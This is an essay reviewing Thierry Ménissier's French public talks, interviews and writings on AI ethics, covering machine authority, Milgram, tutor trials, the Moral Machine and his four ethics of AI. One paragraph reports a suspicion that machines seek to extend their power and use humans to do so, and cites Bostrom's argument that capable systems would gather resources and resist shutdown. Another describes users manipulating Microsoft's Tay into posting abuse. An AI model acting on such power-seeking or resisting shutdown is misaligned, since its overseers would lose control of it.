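# Thierry Ménissier's French-language public articles, interviews and talks on AI

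## Who Ménissier is and where he speaks about AI

Thierry Ménissier is a French political philosopher and a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes. From 2019 to 2024 he directed the Ethics and AI chair, a research programme at MIAI, Grenoble's public institute for artificial intelligence. Since 2019 he has talked about AI to French newspaper readers, radio listeners, civil servants, managers and university staff. Most of what he told them survives in interviews, slides and the titles of talks. The chair's records list only two press articles by him, both written with a colleague.

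Ménissier trained in philosophy and political thought, not computing. The second slide of *Esprit critique et IA* (2026), a talk he gave in Toulouse, lists his qualifications, including the agrégation in philosophy (the competitive national examination for teachers), a postgraduate diploma in the history of science, a doctorate in political thought from the EHESS (a Paris graduate school for the social sciences), and a habilitation in political science (the French qualification for supervising doctorates). He describes his present field as the philosophy of innovation and teaches it in master's programmes at Grenoble's university school of management. The next slide gives the field's basic idea, which is that technological innovations are also "socio-technical" transformations, so a new device changes how people live and work together, and they feel the change as disruption.

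Before he turned to AI, Ménissier wrote mostly about political and moral philosophy. Cairn.info's *Thierry Ménissier*, an author page on a French platform for academic journals, lists pieces on Machiavelli (2003), Dante's idea of empire (2004), Nietzsche's critique of moral responsibility (2010) and civic virtue in corrupt republics (2015). The first title there to mention AI, "A 'Machiavellian moment' for artificial intelligence?" (2020), links it to his earlier interest in Machiavelli. The historian J. G. A. Pocock used "Machiavellian moment" for the point at which a republic confronts its own fragility, and Ménissier applied the phrase to the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian charter for the responsible development of AI. The same year, at a conference in Brussels, he asked whether the idea of voluntary servitude still makes sense in an "algorithmic society", his term for a society whose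 institutions and daily life rely on algorithms. The idea comes from Étienne de La Boétie, who argued in the sixteenth century that tyrants rule because their subjects go along with it.

Ménissier came to AI as a specialist in obedience, civic virtue and institutions. That background helps with questions about why people defer to a machine or what a public service owes its users, but less with what a given system can technically do. The chair's working method was partly a response to that gap.

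### The Ethics and AI chair

MIAI began work in 2019 as one of the first four institutes of its kind in France. The chair, its ethics programme, brought together about fifteen researchers, mostly from the humanities and social sciences. Ménissier's 27-page activity report, *Bilan scientifique chaire éthique-IA MIAI UGA 2019-2024* (2025), covers the chair's work from September 2019 to December 2024. He describes the aim as a dialogue between computing, robotics, philosophy and the social sciences. It was meant to clarify the psychological, moral and political stakes of AI and to arrive at ethical rules compatible with democratic values.

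The report opens with three assumptions, one of which is that scholars in the humanities need scientific and technical knowledge of AI. Ménissier ties this to the "empirical turn" in the philosophy of technology, a shift from judging Technology in general to studying particular devices, and concludes that philosophers have no vantage point above the subject. The chair put this into practice with an eight-session seminar on terms that computer scientists use, including explainability, transparency and bias. Ménissier led the session on fairness in November 2021. The following year he published an article in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, an engineering journal, with Romain Couillet and Denis Trystram, who sat with him on MIAI's working group on sustainable AI.

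He also assumes that philosophy can think properly about AI only alongside other disciplines, especially when the aim is a good ethical or political assessment. The chair therefore ran seminars on law and on health, and its members included a practising lawyer, Sophie Guicherd, and Ambre Davat, who holds a doctorate in signal processing. His last assumption is that dialogue between generations of researchers helps discovery, because it brings in new subjects and original angles. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers gave many of the chair's papers and some of its public lectures. He supervised or co-supervised seven theses, none of which had been defended by the end of 2024. One student had withdrawn in 2021, another had started only in January 2024, and the other five expected to defend in 2025.

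Ménissier calls these assumptions postulates and offers no test of them. The demand for technical knowledge is the one a newspaper reader can hold him to, because the reader can check his remarks about AI systems against how those systems work. It is much harder to judge from a list of seminars whether mixed generations produce more original research.

The chair also had industrial partners. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics invited it to join StorAIge, a project under a European research programme, and the chair received €130,000, which paid for one doctoral contract. The money did not fund Ménissier's public speaking, but it is relevant context when he discusses how companies use AI.

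### Press, radio and signed articles

Of the 17 entries in the report's section on "participation in media life", 13 are Ménissier's, though some of these only loosely count as media. The other four belong to his colleagues Alexandre Bretel, then a doctoral student, and Guicherd, with two each.

| Date | Outlet | Ménissier's part |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | *Investiga'Sciences*, podcast | Conversation with the roboticist Rachid Alami |
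| March 2022 | France Culture, *La Méthode scientifique* | Radio dialogue with the roboticist Raja Chatila on AI ethics |
| July 2022 | *Technikart* | Contribution to a journalist's feature on robots |
| September 2022 | *Le Monde* | Contribution to an article on AI in fiction |
| April 2023 | Novethic | Interview about ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | *L'Incorrect* | Interview: is AI a "great imposture"? |
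| July 2023 | *Le Dauphiné libéré* | Subject of a local news article about his work |
| October 2023 | OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on AI and society | White paper on AI ethics with five other scholars |
| November 2023 | *Libération* | Contribution to an article on Sam Altman, head of OpenAI |
| March 2024 | INTEFP, a state training institute for labour and employment | Five podcast episodes on work |
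| May 2024 | *Yomiuri Shimbun*, Japan | Interview on technology and sport |
| May 2024 | The Conversation France | Signed article with Trystram on frugal AI |
| August 2024 | *Libération* | Signed opinion piece with Marius Bertolucci on a ministry of AI |

Ten items carried Ménissier's own words to a French audience through the press, radio or podcasts, excluding the white paper, the article about him and the Japanese interview. That is about two a year over the chair's five years, so on this evidence he is not a constant media presence. The items reached readers of quite different politics. *Libération* is a left-wing daily, *L'Incorrect* is a conservative monthly, and Novethic covers sustainable business.

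The two signed articles came late, in 2024, and grew out of working relationships. Trystram had already co-written work with Ménissier. Bertolucci, of Aix-Marseille University, had presented his book *L'Homme diminué par l'IA* ("Humanity diminished by AI") at the chair's seminar on 16 July 2024, three weeks before the opinion piece appeared.

### Talks and their audiences

Ménissier spoke at public events far more often than he appeared in newspapers. The report has 60 entries for public lectures, innovation forums and round tables, and he took part in 46 of them, including a few that he shared or chaired. He made two appearances in 2019, two in 2020, nine in 2021, four in 2022, seven in 2023 and 22 in 2024. The first event with ChatGPT in its title was a round table in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released the chatbot. By June he was speaking to staff at his own university about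 education and generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. Demand after ChatGPT's release probably explains much of the rise, although a count of talks cannot prove it.

Most of these events were for professional audiences. He spoke on how public servants can prepare for AI, in November 2021 to the institute that trains senior local government officials and in September 2024 to managers at the Brest metropolitan authority. Corporate hosts included the electricity grid operators Enedis and RTE, the digital arm of the railway company SNCF, and CIGREF, an association of large firms' information technology directors. He also spoke to universities, and in October 2024 he gave a webinar for an agency that pools services for French higher education. One event listed under "public lectures" was a meeting of his own university's senior administration. In 2024 he spoke to the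 general public at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris in January, at the European Bioethics Forum in Strasbourg in February and at a Lyon theatre in October.

Ménissier's subjects varied with his hosts. He spoke at an event with the state employment service about recruitment, to marketing scholars about marketing, and to the national geological survey about using AI to study the subsoil. His talk to the geologists used the division of AI ethics into four kinds that he had published in an academic journal the year before. The talks are therefore less varied than a list of 46 titles suggests, and the repetition across audiences is some evidence of which ideas he considers central.

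The chair's inventory stops in December 2024. The record for 2025 and 2026 has to come from hosts' announcements and is probably incomplete, so it cannot show that he stopped appearing in the press.

The fullest item from this later period is a course for the general public in Grenoble. MIAI's *Society Facing the Challenge of AI* (2025) announced six free lectures on Tuesday evenings from 11 March to 10 June 2025, organised with the Alpine Society of Philosophy. Their stated purpose was to explain why AI calls for philosophical reflection. Université Grenoble Alpes' *La société au défi de l’IA* (2025), the poster for the series, lists the city-centre library as the venue, with Ménissier's two lectures in the auditorium. He opened the series with the problems AI poses for philosophy and closed it by asking whether ethics can protect society from AI's potential harms. In between, the philosophy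 student Antonin Chaplet asked whether anyone can escape AI, and Davat asked whether an objective or neutral AI is possible. Chloé Bonifas and Louis Devillaine spoke about work and social activities, and Léa Chauvière spoke about medicine. Four of these five speakers were doctoral students, so the series applied the chair's assumption about generations in public. MIAI's announcement still called Ménissier the chair's scientific director, although his CV and the Cairn page both list that role as ending in 2024.

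*IA et démocratie* (Gefen and Tallent, 2025), the programme of a Sorbonne webinar run by Gefen and Tallent, scheduled him to speak on 18 June 2026 under the title "What does AI lack in order to be political?" Anyone could join online without registering, and Aix-Marseille Université's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2026) advertised the series to a wider academic public as a hybrid seminar. On 24 June he gave the Toulouse talk, on critical thinking and the "conflict of intelligences", at an event about generative AI and the future of the university.

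### How far each kind of source can be relied on

A signed article is the best evidence of what Ménissier is prepared to defend, because he had time to choose the words and put his name to them. The evidence is slightly weaker for the two articles he co-wrote, one with Trystram and one with Bertolucci. He is responsible for everything in both, but readers can't tell which sentences he drafted, so it would be rash to treat a technical estimate or a turn of phrase as distinctively his.

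In press interviews, a journalist picks the questions and an editor cuts the answers. The long question-and-answer pieces in Novethic and *L'Incorrect* at least let a reader follow his line of thought. In the *Le Monde* and *Libération* articles, he contributes to stories that reporters framed. Ménissier puts his own name first in most entries of the chair's report, so the *Le Monde* article looks at a glance like something he wrote. Only the label "contribution to an article" and the credit to the journalist Elisa Thévenet show that he didn't. Radio and podcasts preserve more of his reasoning, though unscripted speech is looser than print and deserves a more forgiving reading.

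Recordings are much more useful than any other source for Ménissier's talks, and the report links to replays of several, including the Strasbourg forum. The slides from Toulouse consist largely of quotations: Stanley Milgram on obedience, Harry Frankfurt on bullshit, a speech from *Hamlet*. They show that Ménissier presented these passages, but not whether he agreed with them, qualified them or used them as a foil. On one slide, he asks whether Milgram's experiments take on a new meaning now that people submit to machines, but any answer he gave was spoken. The talk's title is a call to accept the conflict of intelligences, but the same phrase appears on a later slide with a question mark.

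The Sorbonne page is an advance programme, so it gives even less information. It shows that Gefen and Tallent planned a session with Ménissier and gives his intended title, but it doesn't show whether the session took place or how he would have answered his own question.

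## Hype, generative AI and the authority of machines

Ménissier (2024) proposes five research hypotheses in *Ethique et Intelligence artificielle*, the slides for his October webinar to French universities. They are that "AI" is a confused metaphor, that society expects a great deal of the technology, that it aggravates the ambiguities between humans and machines typical of the modern age, that it requires a new philosophy of technology, and that AI ethics is itself vague.

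### Why a confused metaphor feeds hype

The slide gives no argument for the metaphor claim, but the link to hype is easy to reconstruct. A metaphor carries what we know about one thing over to another. People who hear that a machine is intelligent will tend to credit it with other things they associate with intelligence, such as understanding or good judgement, even if it only sorts images. The same name also covers very different systems, so an impressive chatbot can raise expectations of a recruitment tool that works differently.

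In *L'IA, entre raison et magie*, his foreword to a set of journal articles, Ménissier (2022) described AI as a worldwide social and technical system that orders and regulates everything it can capture as data. He added that the system's efficiency does not explain it. People can see that something works without knowing why, which makes it easy to make promises about it.

The philosopher Anne Alombert makes a similar complaint in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective* (2025), where she treats the term as one symptom of a wider habit of describing digital products as if they had minds, as in "smart" phones and machine "learning". But the word is more than marketing, because researchers are again pursuing general AI. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *Où nous mène l’intelligence artificielle d’aujourd’hui*, report that progress in generative AI has brought the field back to this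 goal, which it had long given up, though they agree that intelligence is hard to characterise.

Research on the French press gives some support to the hypothesis about high expectations. Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* analyses 13,795 articles that nine national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022. Government announcements and the activities of digital companies prompted much of the coverage, which reached a new high in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. But newspapers also published many articles about risk in 2015, after an open letter on autonomous weapons whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The analysis shows who drove the coverage, but not whether readers believed it.

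Ménissier's own usage is open to the complaint he makes. In *Confiance en l'intelligence artificielle et autorité des machines*, Ménissier (2021) deliberately uses "AI" in a broad sense that includes data-driven algorithms and robots. He then treats blockchain as almost a model case for AI technologies in general, which he describes as machines that learn. But a blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and it doesn't learn. Like the metaphor, his account gives one device the properties of another, which is a significant slip for someone who asks philosophers to know the technology.

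The confusion in the name "artificial intelligence" also doesn't settle how capable the systems are. People may overrate a system because it is called intelligent or underrate it because they distrust the word, and only tests of what it does can show which mistake they have made.

### Press remarks and extreme risk

Ménissier's activity report reproduces the headline of his Novethic interview, which quotes him as saying that with ChatGPT we "finally" face an ethically worrying phenomenon. The quotation doesn't explain what worried him or why. The titles of the *L'Incorrect* interview and the *Le Monde* feature don't show his views either. *Libération*'s headline for its article on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI described a victory of people in a hurry over the prudent, but that framing is the newspaper's.

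Ménissier touched on extreme risk in the 2024 webinar, on a slide about Pierre Cassou-Noguès's book *La Bienveillance des machines* (2022). He wrote that one may suspect machines of showing an "interest" in endlessly extending their power to act, and even of using humans to do so. His example is self-tracking, in which sensors measure a person's pulse or steps and send alerts for the person's own good. He put "interest" in quotation marks and called the idea a suspicion, so he did not go as far as claiming that machines have goals. The companies that sell the devices have an obvious interest in people using them more, which explains the example well enough. Researchers who fear a loss of human control, such as Nick Bostrom, instead argue that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off.

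Another slide in the webinar lists other writers' verdicts on the current situation, from "fascinating" (the philosopher Daniel Andler) through "serious but not desperate" (Alexei Grinbaum) and "catastrophic" (Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue) to "totally desperate" (Bertolucci). Ménissier didn't place himself on this scale, and co-signing an opinion piece with Bertolucci two months earlier doesn't show that he considers the situation desperate. In the slides for his June 2026 talk in Toulouse, he used the language of tragedy mainly for the climate. He described nature, society and technology as three orders that no longer turn together, and technology as now part of the problem it once solved.

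### Can a machine bullshit?

One of Ménissier's Toulouse slides, headed "The era of the bullshit machine", includes a passage from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Frankfurt observes in the passage that bullshit is everywhere, but that scholars have hardly studied it because most people trust themselves to spot it. Later in the essay, he defines a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true, as long as it serves his purpose, and who hides this indifference from his audience. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it.

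The charge has a basis in how chatbots work. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, so it can produce an invented reference as fluently as a real one. France's committee on digital ethics, the CNPEN (2023), listed the relation to truth among the ethical issues that generative AI raises.

Frankfurt, however, was describing a speaker with a purpose and something to hide. To address this, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) distinguishes "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. The paper concludes that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

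That definition may be too easy to meet, since dice have no concern for truth either. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, question the assumptions about authorship in this debate, especially the contrast between what a chatbot appears to do and what it really does. If they are right, there is little point in looking for a missing intention in the machine. The people around it are easier to judge. A consultant who pastes unread chatbot text into a report to look thorough meets Frankfurt's full definition, whether or not the chatbot does.

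A bullshitter can still say something true, so the quality of the text is a separate question. Mathematics offers a clean test. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send points to other points by polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant computed from the derivatives of those formulas is a nonzero constant, then another set of polynomials reverses the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place, which means that nothing can reverse the map. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would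 have been highly unlikely to find it.

We can accept this result without knowing whether Fable cares about truth. "Bullshit machine" is therefore wrong as a general verdict on what generative AI produces. It works better as a warning about text that nobody checks, which readers can judge only by its fluency. Developers have narrowed the gap between fluency and correctness by rewarding models during training for solutions to maths and coding problems that pass automatic checks, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

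### From trust to authority

Ménissier's "authority of machines" is the standing a machine gains when people defer to its output instead of judging for themselves. He makes the full argument in the 2021 article, starting from everyday use. People who book a trip or transfer money through an app have to trust it to do what they ask, and designers encourage this trust with interfaces that make a device feel like an assistant or a friend. Ménissier doubts that relying on a tool is trust in the full sense. He criticises the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on "trustworthy AI" for mixing technical criteria such as robustness with democratic values such as non-discrimination.

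He then moves from trust to authority. Public bodies and companies increasingly justify their decisions by the quality of the expertise behind them, and AI supplies a growing share of that expertise. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that authority, not truth, makes the law, and Ménissier thinks data-based expertise is now proving him wrong. He accepts that machines are not subjects and so cannot author their own actions. But he argues that users who rely on a machine's expertise implicitly authorise it to become the impersonal "author" of what they do. He thinks this gives the machine a political form of authority, like that of an institution, although he says he does not want to hand political power to machines. He suggests that a crisis of human responsibility may follow.

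Hobbes is an awkward source for this argument. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), the author is the one who authorises an act and owns it, while the actor carries it out. Hobbes adds that inanimate things cannot be authors. On his terms, someone who lets an algorithm pick their investments is still the author of the choice and has to answer for it. That undercuts the claim that authorship passes to the machine, but people may still stop feeling responsible, a psychological worry for which Ménissier turns to Stanley Milgram.

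### The Milgram analogy

Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. Each volunteer thought he was helping with a study of memory. The experimenter made him the "teacher" and told him to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks rose 15 volts at a time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter worked through a fixed series of prompts, first asking him to continue and finally telling him he had no choice. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts.

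Milgram's explanation was the "agentic state", in which a person accepts total control by someone of higher status and sees himself as an instrument of that person's will. Ménissier asks whether new technologies put people in the same state. In his analogy, the AI system takes the experimenter's place, and its reputation for expertise replaces the laboratory's prestige. The user takes the volunteer's place, follows the system's advice and no longer feels responsible for the decision.

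Later researchers have criticised Milgram's explanation as well as his methods. Diana Baumrind, in *Some Thoughts on Ethics of Research* (1964), objected to the distress he caused his volunteers. Jerry Burger's partial replication, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70% of participants were ready to go on, against 82.5% at that point in Milgram's comparable study, so the behaviour seems fairly robust. Milgram's explanation of it is less well supported. Gina Perry and colleagues, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), found in Milgram's records that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, in *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), argue that those who continued identified with the scientific project and thought they were doing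 something worthwhile. If so, the explanation Ménissier relies on is the weakest part of Milgram's work.

Milgram's experimenter also differed from a machine in that he stood in the room, gave orders and insisted. When he gave the orders by telephone, obedience fell to about one in five. A chatbot is closer to the voice on the telephone, and the user has usually asked for its advice. Milgram's volunteers also had to weigh the orders against a victim's suffering, whereas someone who takes an AI system's investment advice is mostly risking their own money, and may be right to think the system knows better. The analogy fits best when an employee applies a machine's output to somebody else, such as an official who refuses a benefit because of a risk score, though even then much of the authority belongs to the employer.

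To test his hypothesis, Ménissier proposed experiments in which people receive conflicting advice from a human and an expert AI system. One series would involve ordinary people and the other experts or public officials. Both would cover routine calculations and emotionally charged decisions about health or life. In some versions, participants would not know which advice came from the machine. One case is a fire in a "smart" building, where a trusted AI system tells the occupant to leave by the window while a firefighter gives advice through the door. He reported no results. The closest precedent in Milgram's work is a variant in which two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and no volunteer went on to 450 volts.

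Other researchers have studied part of this question experimentally. Paul Robinette and colleagues, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), staged a fire with artificial smoke and had a robot show people the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly. The experiment shows overtrust in a machine but not a preference for machines over people, because no firefighter offered a different route. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. So Ménissier is right that people defer to machines, sometimes when they shouldn't, but resisting a reliable machine can be just as unwise.

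### Cognitive delegation and the tutor trials

In Toulouse, Ménissier put cognitive delegation, or handing thinking over to a tool, at the top of his list of current risks to teaching and learning, ahead of a loss of agency and a loss of sovereignty. The worry is very old. In *Penser avec l’IA ou laisser l’IA Penser*, a talk at the same event, Pérez-Sanagustín (2026) quoted the warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make learners forgetful. But writing also preserved that warning, so we should count what a tool makes possible as well as what it replaces.

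Recent evidence for the worry includes an MIT preprint from June 2025 that compared people who wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. Wong (2026), in *IA : Intelligence Artificielle*, quotes its finding that chatbot users "consistently underperformed" over four months. Only 18 of the 54 participants came back for the last session, so the study is weak evidence of lasting harm.

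Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 are more informative, and their results differ. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026), Google DeepMind tested Google's own Gemini tutor and reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, though stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Philip Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy's exercises produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors at a US university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to a tutor lowered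 final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The university result fits Ménissier's warning, while the Sierra Leone result is evidence against the claim that AI tutors harm learning in general. The Tennessee result is weak evidence either way, because students rarely opened the tutor and so couldn't delegate much to it. None of these outcomes directly measures delegation. Grades could fall because students let the tutor do their thinking, because it taught badly, or because it took time from better ways of studying. The teachers' role in Sierra Leone may explain the contrast with the university result, but this is a guess, because the trials also differed in country, age group and subject. Ménissier's warning is reasonable for students who use AI unsupervised, but it needs evidence about what they do with the tool as well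 as how they score.

### The conflict of intelligences

In Toulouse, Ménissier responded by comparing AI with other forms of intelligence, not only the human kind. His slides begin with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued in 1934 that even a tick lives in its own world, made up of the few things it can sense and act on. Ménissier suggested that the philosophical revolution of our time is ethology, the study of animal behaviour, rather than quantum physics or AI. He then cited Peter Godfrey-Smith on octopuses and Francis Hallé on trees, and concluded that all living beings draw their intelligence from the worlds they build. He also distinguished several forms of human intelligence, including scientific calculation, the craftsman's feel for materials and the artist's sense of nuance.

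This offers an alternative to the confused metaphor. If intelligence is a living being's way of dealing with its surroundings, then a system that writes fluent text has matched one human skill but little else that counts as intelligence. The argument is weakest on plants. Amedeo Alpi and colleagues, in *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* (2007), objected that comparisons between plant signals and nervous systems rest on superficial analogies. Extending the word "intelligence" to an oak also makes it harder to deny it to a chatbot. Ménissier's slides even cite Dominique Lestel for the idea of continuity between living beings and machines, which makes it less clear where the conflict lies.

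Ménissier paired the word "conflict" with a reference to Immanuel Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), and wrote next to it that judgement needs a new foundation. In that book, which is about universities, Kant argued that the philosophy faculty should be free to examine what the faculties of theology, law and medicine taught under government authority, and that this dispute should never end. Applied to AI, this suggests that people should keep questioning a machine's output even when it is usually right. A useful qualification comes from Tilmant (2026), who said in *Des outils grand public aux infrastructures locales*, another talk at the Toulouse event, that critical thinking isn't a spirit of distrust, except towards one's own thinking.

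To train this judgement, Ménissier proposed a "philosophy of exercise", preparation for taking the initiative, and improvisation as both a state of mind and a method. He linked these to bodily engagement, chance discovery and what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Peirce held that only abduction introduces new ideas. Abduction probably no longer separates people from machines, since an AI model helped to find a counterexample that brute force would almost certainly have missed. The case for practice doesn't depend on that separation, however. Jazz musicians can improvise because they have spent years practising scales, and students who hand every first attempt to a chatbot will have much less to improvise with.

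## Four kinds of AI ethics and the case of frugal AI

Ménissier thinks AI ethics is vague, and to remedy this he proposes dividing it by field. In his October 2024 webinar, he presented the "four ethics of AI" that he had published in 2023.

| Field | Who practises it | What it judges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer ethics | Computer scientists | The design of AI systems and the values behind the code | Making a system's output explainable |
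| Ethics of autonomous machines | Roboticists and users | How machines with some independence behave | Microsoft's chatbot Tay |
| Digital and data ethics | Companies, public authorities and users | Online platforms, and how people create and manage data | Who gains power from health data |
| Ethics of uses | Philosophers, citizens and public authorities | What AI systems mean to a society and how they fit its values | Designing a heart implant with patients |

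Ménissier divides the values of computer ethics into epistemic ones, such as explainability and transparency, and social ones, such as fairness. A system can satisfy one kind without the other. For example, a bank may be able to explain exactly why its software refused a loan, but the reason may still be unfair. The health data example comes from a talk he gave in Montevideo two weeks after the webinar. The talk's title lists doctors, the state and digital companies as three powers that such data can serve.

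Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours it was posting sexist, racist and antisemitic remarks. Ménissier treats this as a classic question of education, which is how to bring up a newborn that has great powers of calculation and is always around people. But some users had set out to corrupt Tay, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, so Microsoft had also failed to secure it. The comparison with raising a child suits later chatbots better, because developers train them on human judgements of their answers before releasing them.

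Tay could also appear in the other three rows. Its built-in filters were too weak, Twitter users fed it abuse, and the public had to work out what it wanted from a talking machine. The scheme is therefore better for sorting questions than for sorting systems, and it is mainly useful for identifying who is missing from a discussion.

### What changed after 2019

Ménissier had no such scheme when the chair began. In *Quelle éthique pour l’IA ?*, presented at a conference in Grenoble, Ménissier (2019) asked what the "of" in "ethics of AI" means. It could mean that general ethics adjusts to a new technology, as it did to electricity in the nineteenth century. It could also mean a specialist ethics that belongs to computer scientists, much as bioethics belongs to doctors. On this second view, AI ethics is a branch of computer ethics, and computer scientists have to justify their choices to users.

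Ménissier thought AI needed an ethics because it disturbs the link between what people do and their responsibility for it. Predictive genetic medicine, for example, might make parents responsible for a condition they could have treated before birth.

By 2024 Ménissier treated computer ethics as only one of four fields, and he gave users a place in the other three. He had earlier presented users as people to whom experts owe an explanation, but now they helped do the ethics. His treatment of the environment also changed. In 2019 he mentioned energy as something AI would help manage through "smart" electricity grids, and didn't discuss the electricity that AI itself consumes. By November 2022 he was speaking about the ethics of frugal AI.

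### The complaint about calculation

Ménissier's complaint about consequentialism stayed the same. Consequentialism judges an action by its effects, and utilitarianism, its best-known version, gives equal weight to everyone's well-being. He uses the two terms almost interchangeably. On the 2024 slide he wrote that utilitarian reasoning has an "implicit primacy" in AI ethics. In 2019 he had explained that it appeals because people can use it to judge any new product without settling the answer in advance.

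Ménissier argued against consequentialism that people seldom foresee what an innovation will do, because users find uses for products that the designers never imagined. That is true, but it is a problem for any ethics concerned with what happens to people. A designer with a duty not to harm users also has to predict what will harm them, and consequentialists can at least work with probabilities.

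Calculation may not be as dominant as he suggests, either. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents and found that they converged on principles such as transparency, fairness and avoiding harm, which look more like duties than calculations. His complaint fits engineering teams better, since they usually work towards a measurable target.

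Ménissier wants people to use four forms of reasoning together. In consequentialism, they calculate individual and collective interests. In deontology, which he illustrates with Kant, they set themselves rules and follow them out of duty. In aretaism, they ask how to become better people by cultivating virtues such as courage and generosity. In what he calls axiologism, they conform to a value they consider supreme. His examples are God's will for monotheists, nature for the philosopher Hans Jonas and the nation for the historian Ernest Renan.

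Philosophers usually list only the first three, and the fourth, axiologism, is the least distinct. Someone who puts nature above everything can treat it as a goal to promote, which is a consequentialist view, or as a limit never to cross, which is a duty-based view. Axiologism also provides no way to decide whether to put nature or the nation first.

Aretaism faces a different objection, that demanding moral excellence is paternalistic. Ménissier cites Ruwen Ogien, a French philosopher who held this view and defended a minimal ethics of not harming others. Ménissier responds by separating two ambitions. The modest one, which Ogien could probably accept, is to make sure that technology doesn't prevent us from leading a moral life. The higher one is to become better people through technology.

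### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is Ménissier's main example of calculation gone wrong. Visitors to this website, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, and each choice killed different characters. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results as *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), and Ménissier puts the total at 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries or regions.

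His first objection in the webinar was that many ethicists see no ethical meaning in the trolley problem, the puzzle behind the website, in which a driver can steer a runaway tram towards one person instead of five. He cited Philippa Foot, who introduced the case in 1967, but she used it to make an ethical argument. She compared the driver with a judge who could save five hostages from rioters by having an innocent person executed. Both would sacrifice one person to save five, yet most of us would accept the driver's choice and condemn the judge's. Foot concluded that a duty not to harm weighs more than a duty to help. Her argument supports using several forms of reasoning, but not dismissing the puzzle.

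His second objection was that the experiment shows no understanding of cultural contexts, because computer scientists do not yet talk to anthropologists. He was wrong about the paper. Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries. Respondents in the cluster that included many Asian countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old, and people from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Joseph Henrich, one of the co-authors, trained as an anthropologist. A narrower objection still holds, because a click records a preference without the reasons behind it, and the visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they didn't represent their countries.

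The website was not purely consequentialist either, since it tested whether people care about obeying the law or leaving the car on its course. Ménissier's 2019 argument is stronger. Whatever the visitor chooses, somebody dies, and he called this a "tragic sophism" that leads to despair. The forced choice between victims leaves out the work engineers can do on the brakes, the speed limit and the street.

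### An implant for people with heart failure

Ménissier's alternative starts with the people who will live with the device. From 2019 to 2021 he worked with Ambre Davat and the communication scholar Fabienne Martin-Juchat on Real World for Clinic, a European project about connected implants that monitor people with heart failure while they live at home. The team held 18 co-design sessions with a group of partner patients, 26 further interviews, two workshops and one conference day.

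They first worked out a shared definition of the device: who would use it, what risks and benefits patients saw in it, and what the ideal care team would look like. They then turned to the forms of reasoning.

Ménissier listed better medical and economic indicators under consequences; fewer emergency admissions would be an obvious example. He listed the principles of bioethics, which include informed consent, under duties. His higher values were a democratic ideal and respect for the body's integrity. These matter when a patient wants a say in who sees the data, or doesn't want an implanted sensor however good the indicators are. He listed patient education under aretaism.

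That last item makes sense as a virtue if patients learn to judge their own symptoms and decide when to seek help. Teaching them only to obey the implant's alerts would not develop that judgment. The patients' influence is also easiest to trace in education, because Davat and Martin-Juchat later published work on patients' information needs and on training materials designed with patients.

Ménissier's slides give no case in which a duty or a value overrode the indicators and changed the device. The patients who attended a long series of sessions were probably fitter and more motivated than most people with heart failure. The project shows that patients can take part in this kind of ethics, but it is weaker evidence that the four forms of ethics lead to a different implant.

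### Frugal AI and the rebound effect

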